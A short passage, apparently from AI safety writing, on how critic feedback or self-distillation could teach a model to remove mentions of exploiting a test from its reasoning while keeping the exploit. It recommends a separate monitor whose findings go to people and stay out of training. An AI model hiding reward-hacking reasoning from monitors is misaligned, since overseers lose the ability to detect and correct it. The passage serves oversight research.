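Verbal feedback could create the same pressure without a numeric penalty. Suppose a critic reads the generator's reasoning and objects to a sentence about exploiting a test. The generator could then drop the exploit or just the sentence about it, and a critic that relies on the reasoning can't distinguish the two. Self-distillation might reinforce removing the sentence if it trains on the reasoning as well as the answer, because a teacher with the objection in its context may assign the sentence a lower probability. It is safer to have a separate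 monitor read the reasoning and report to people, and to keep its findings out of the generator's feedback and training.
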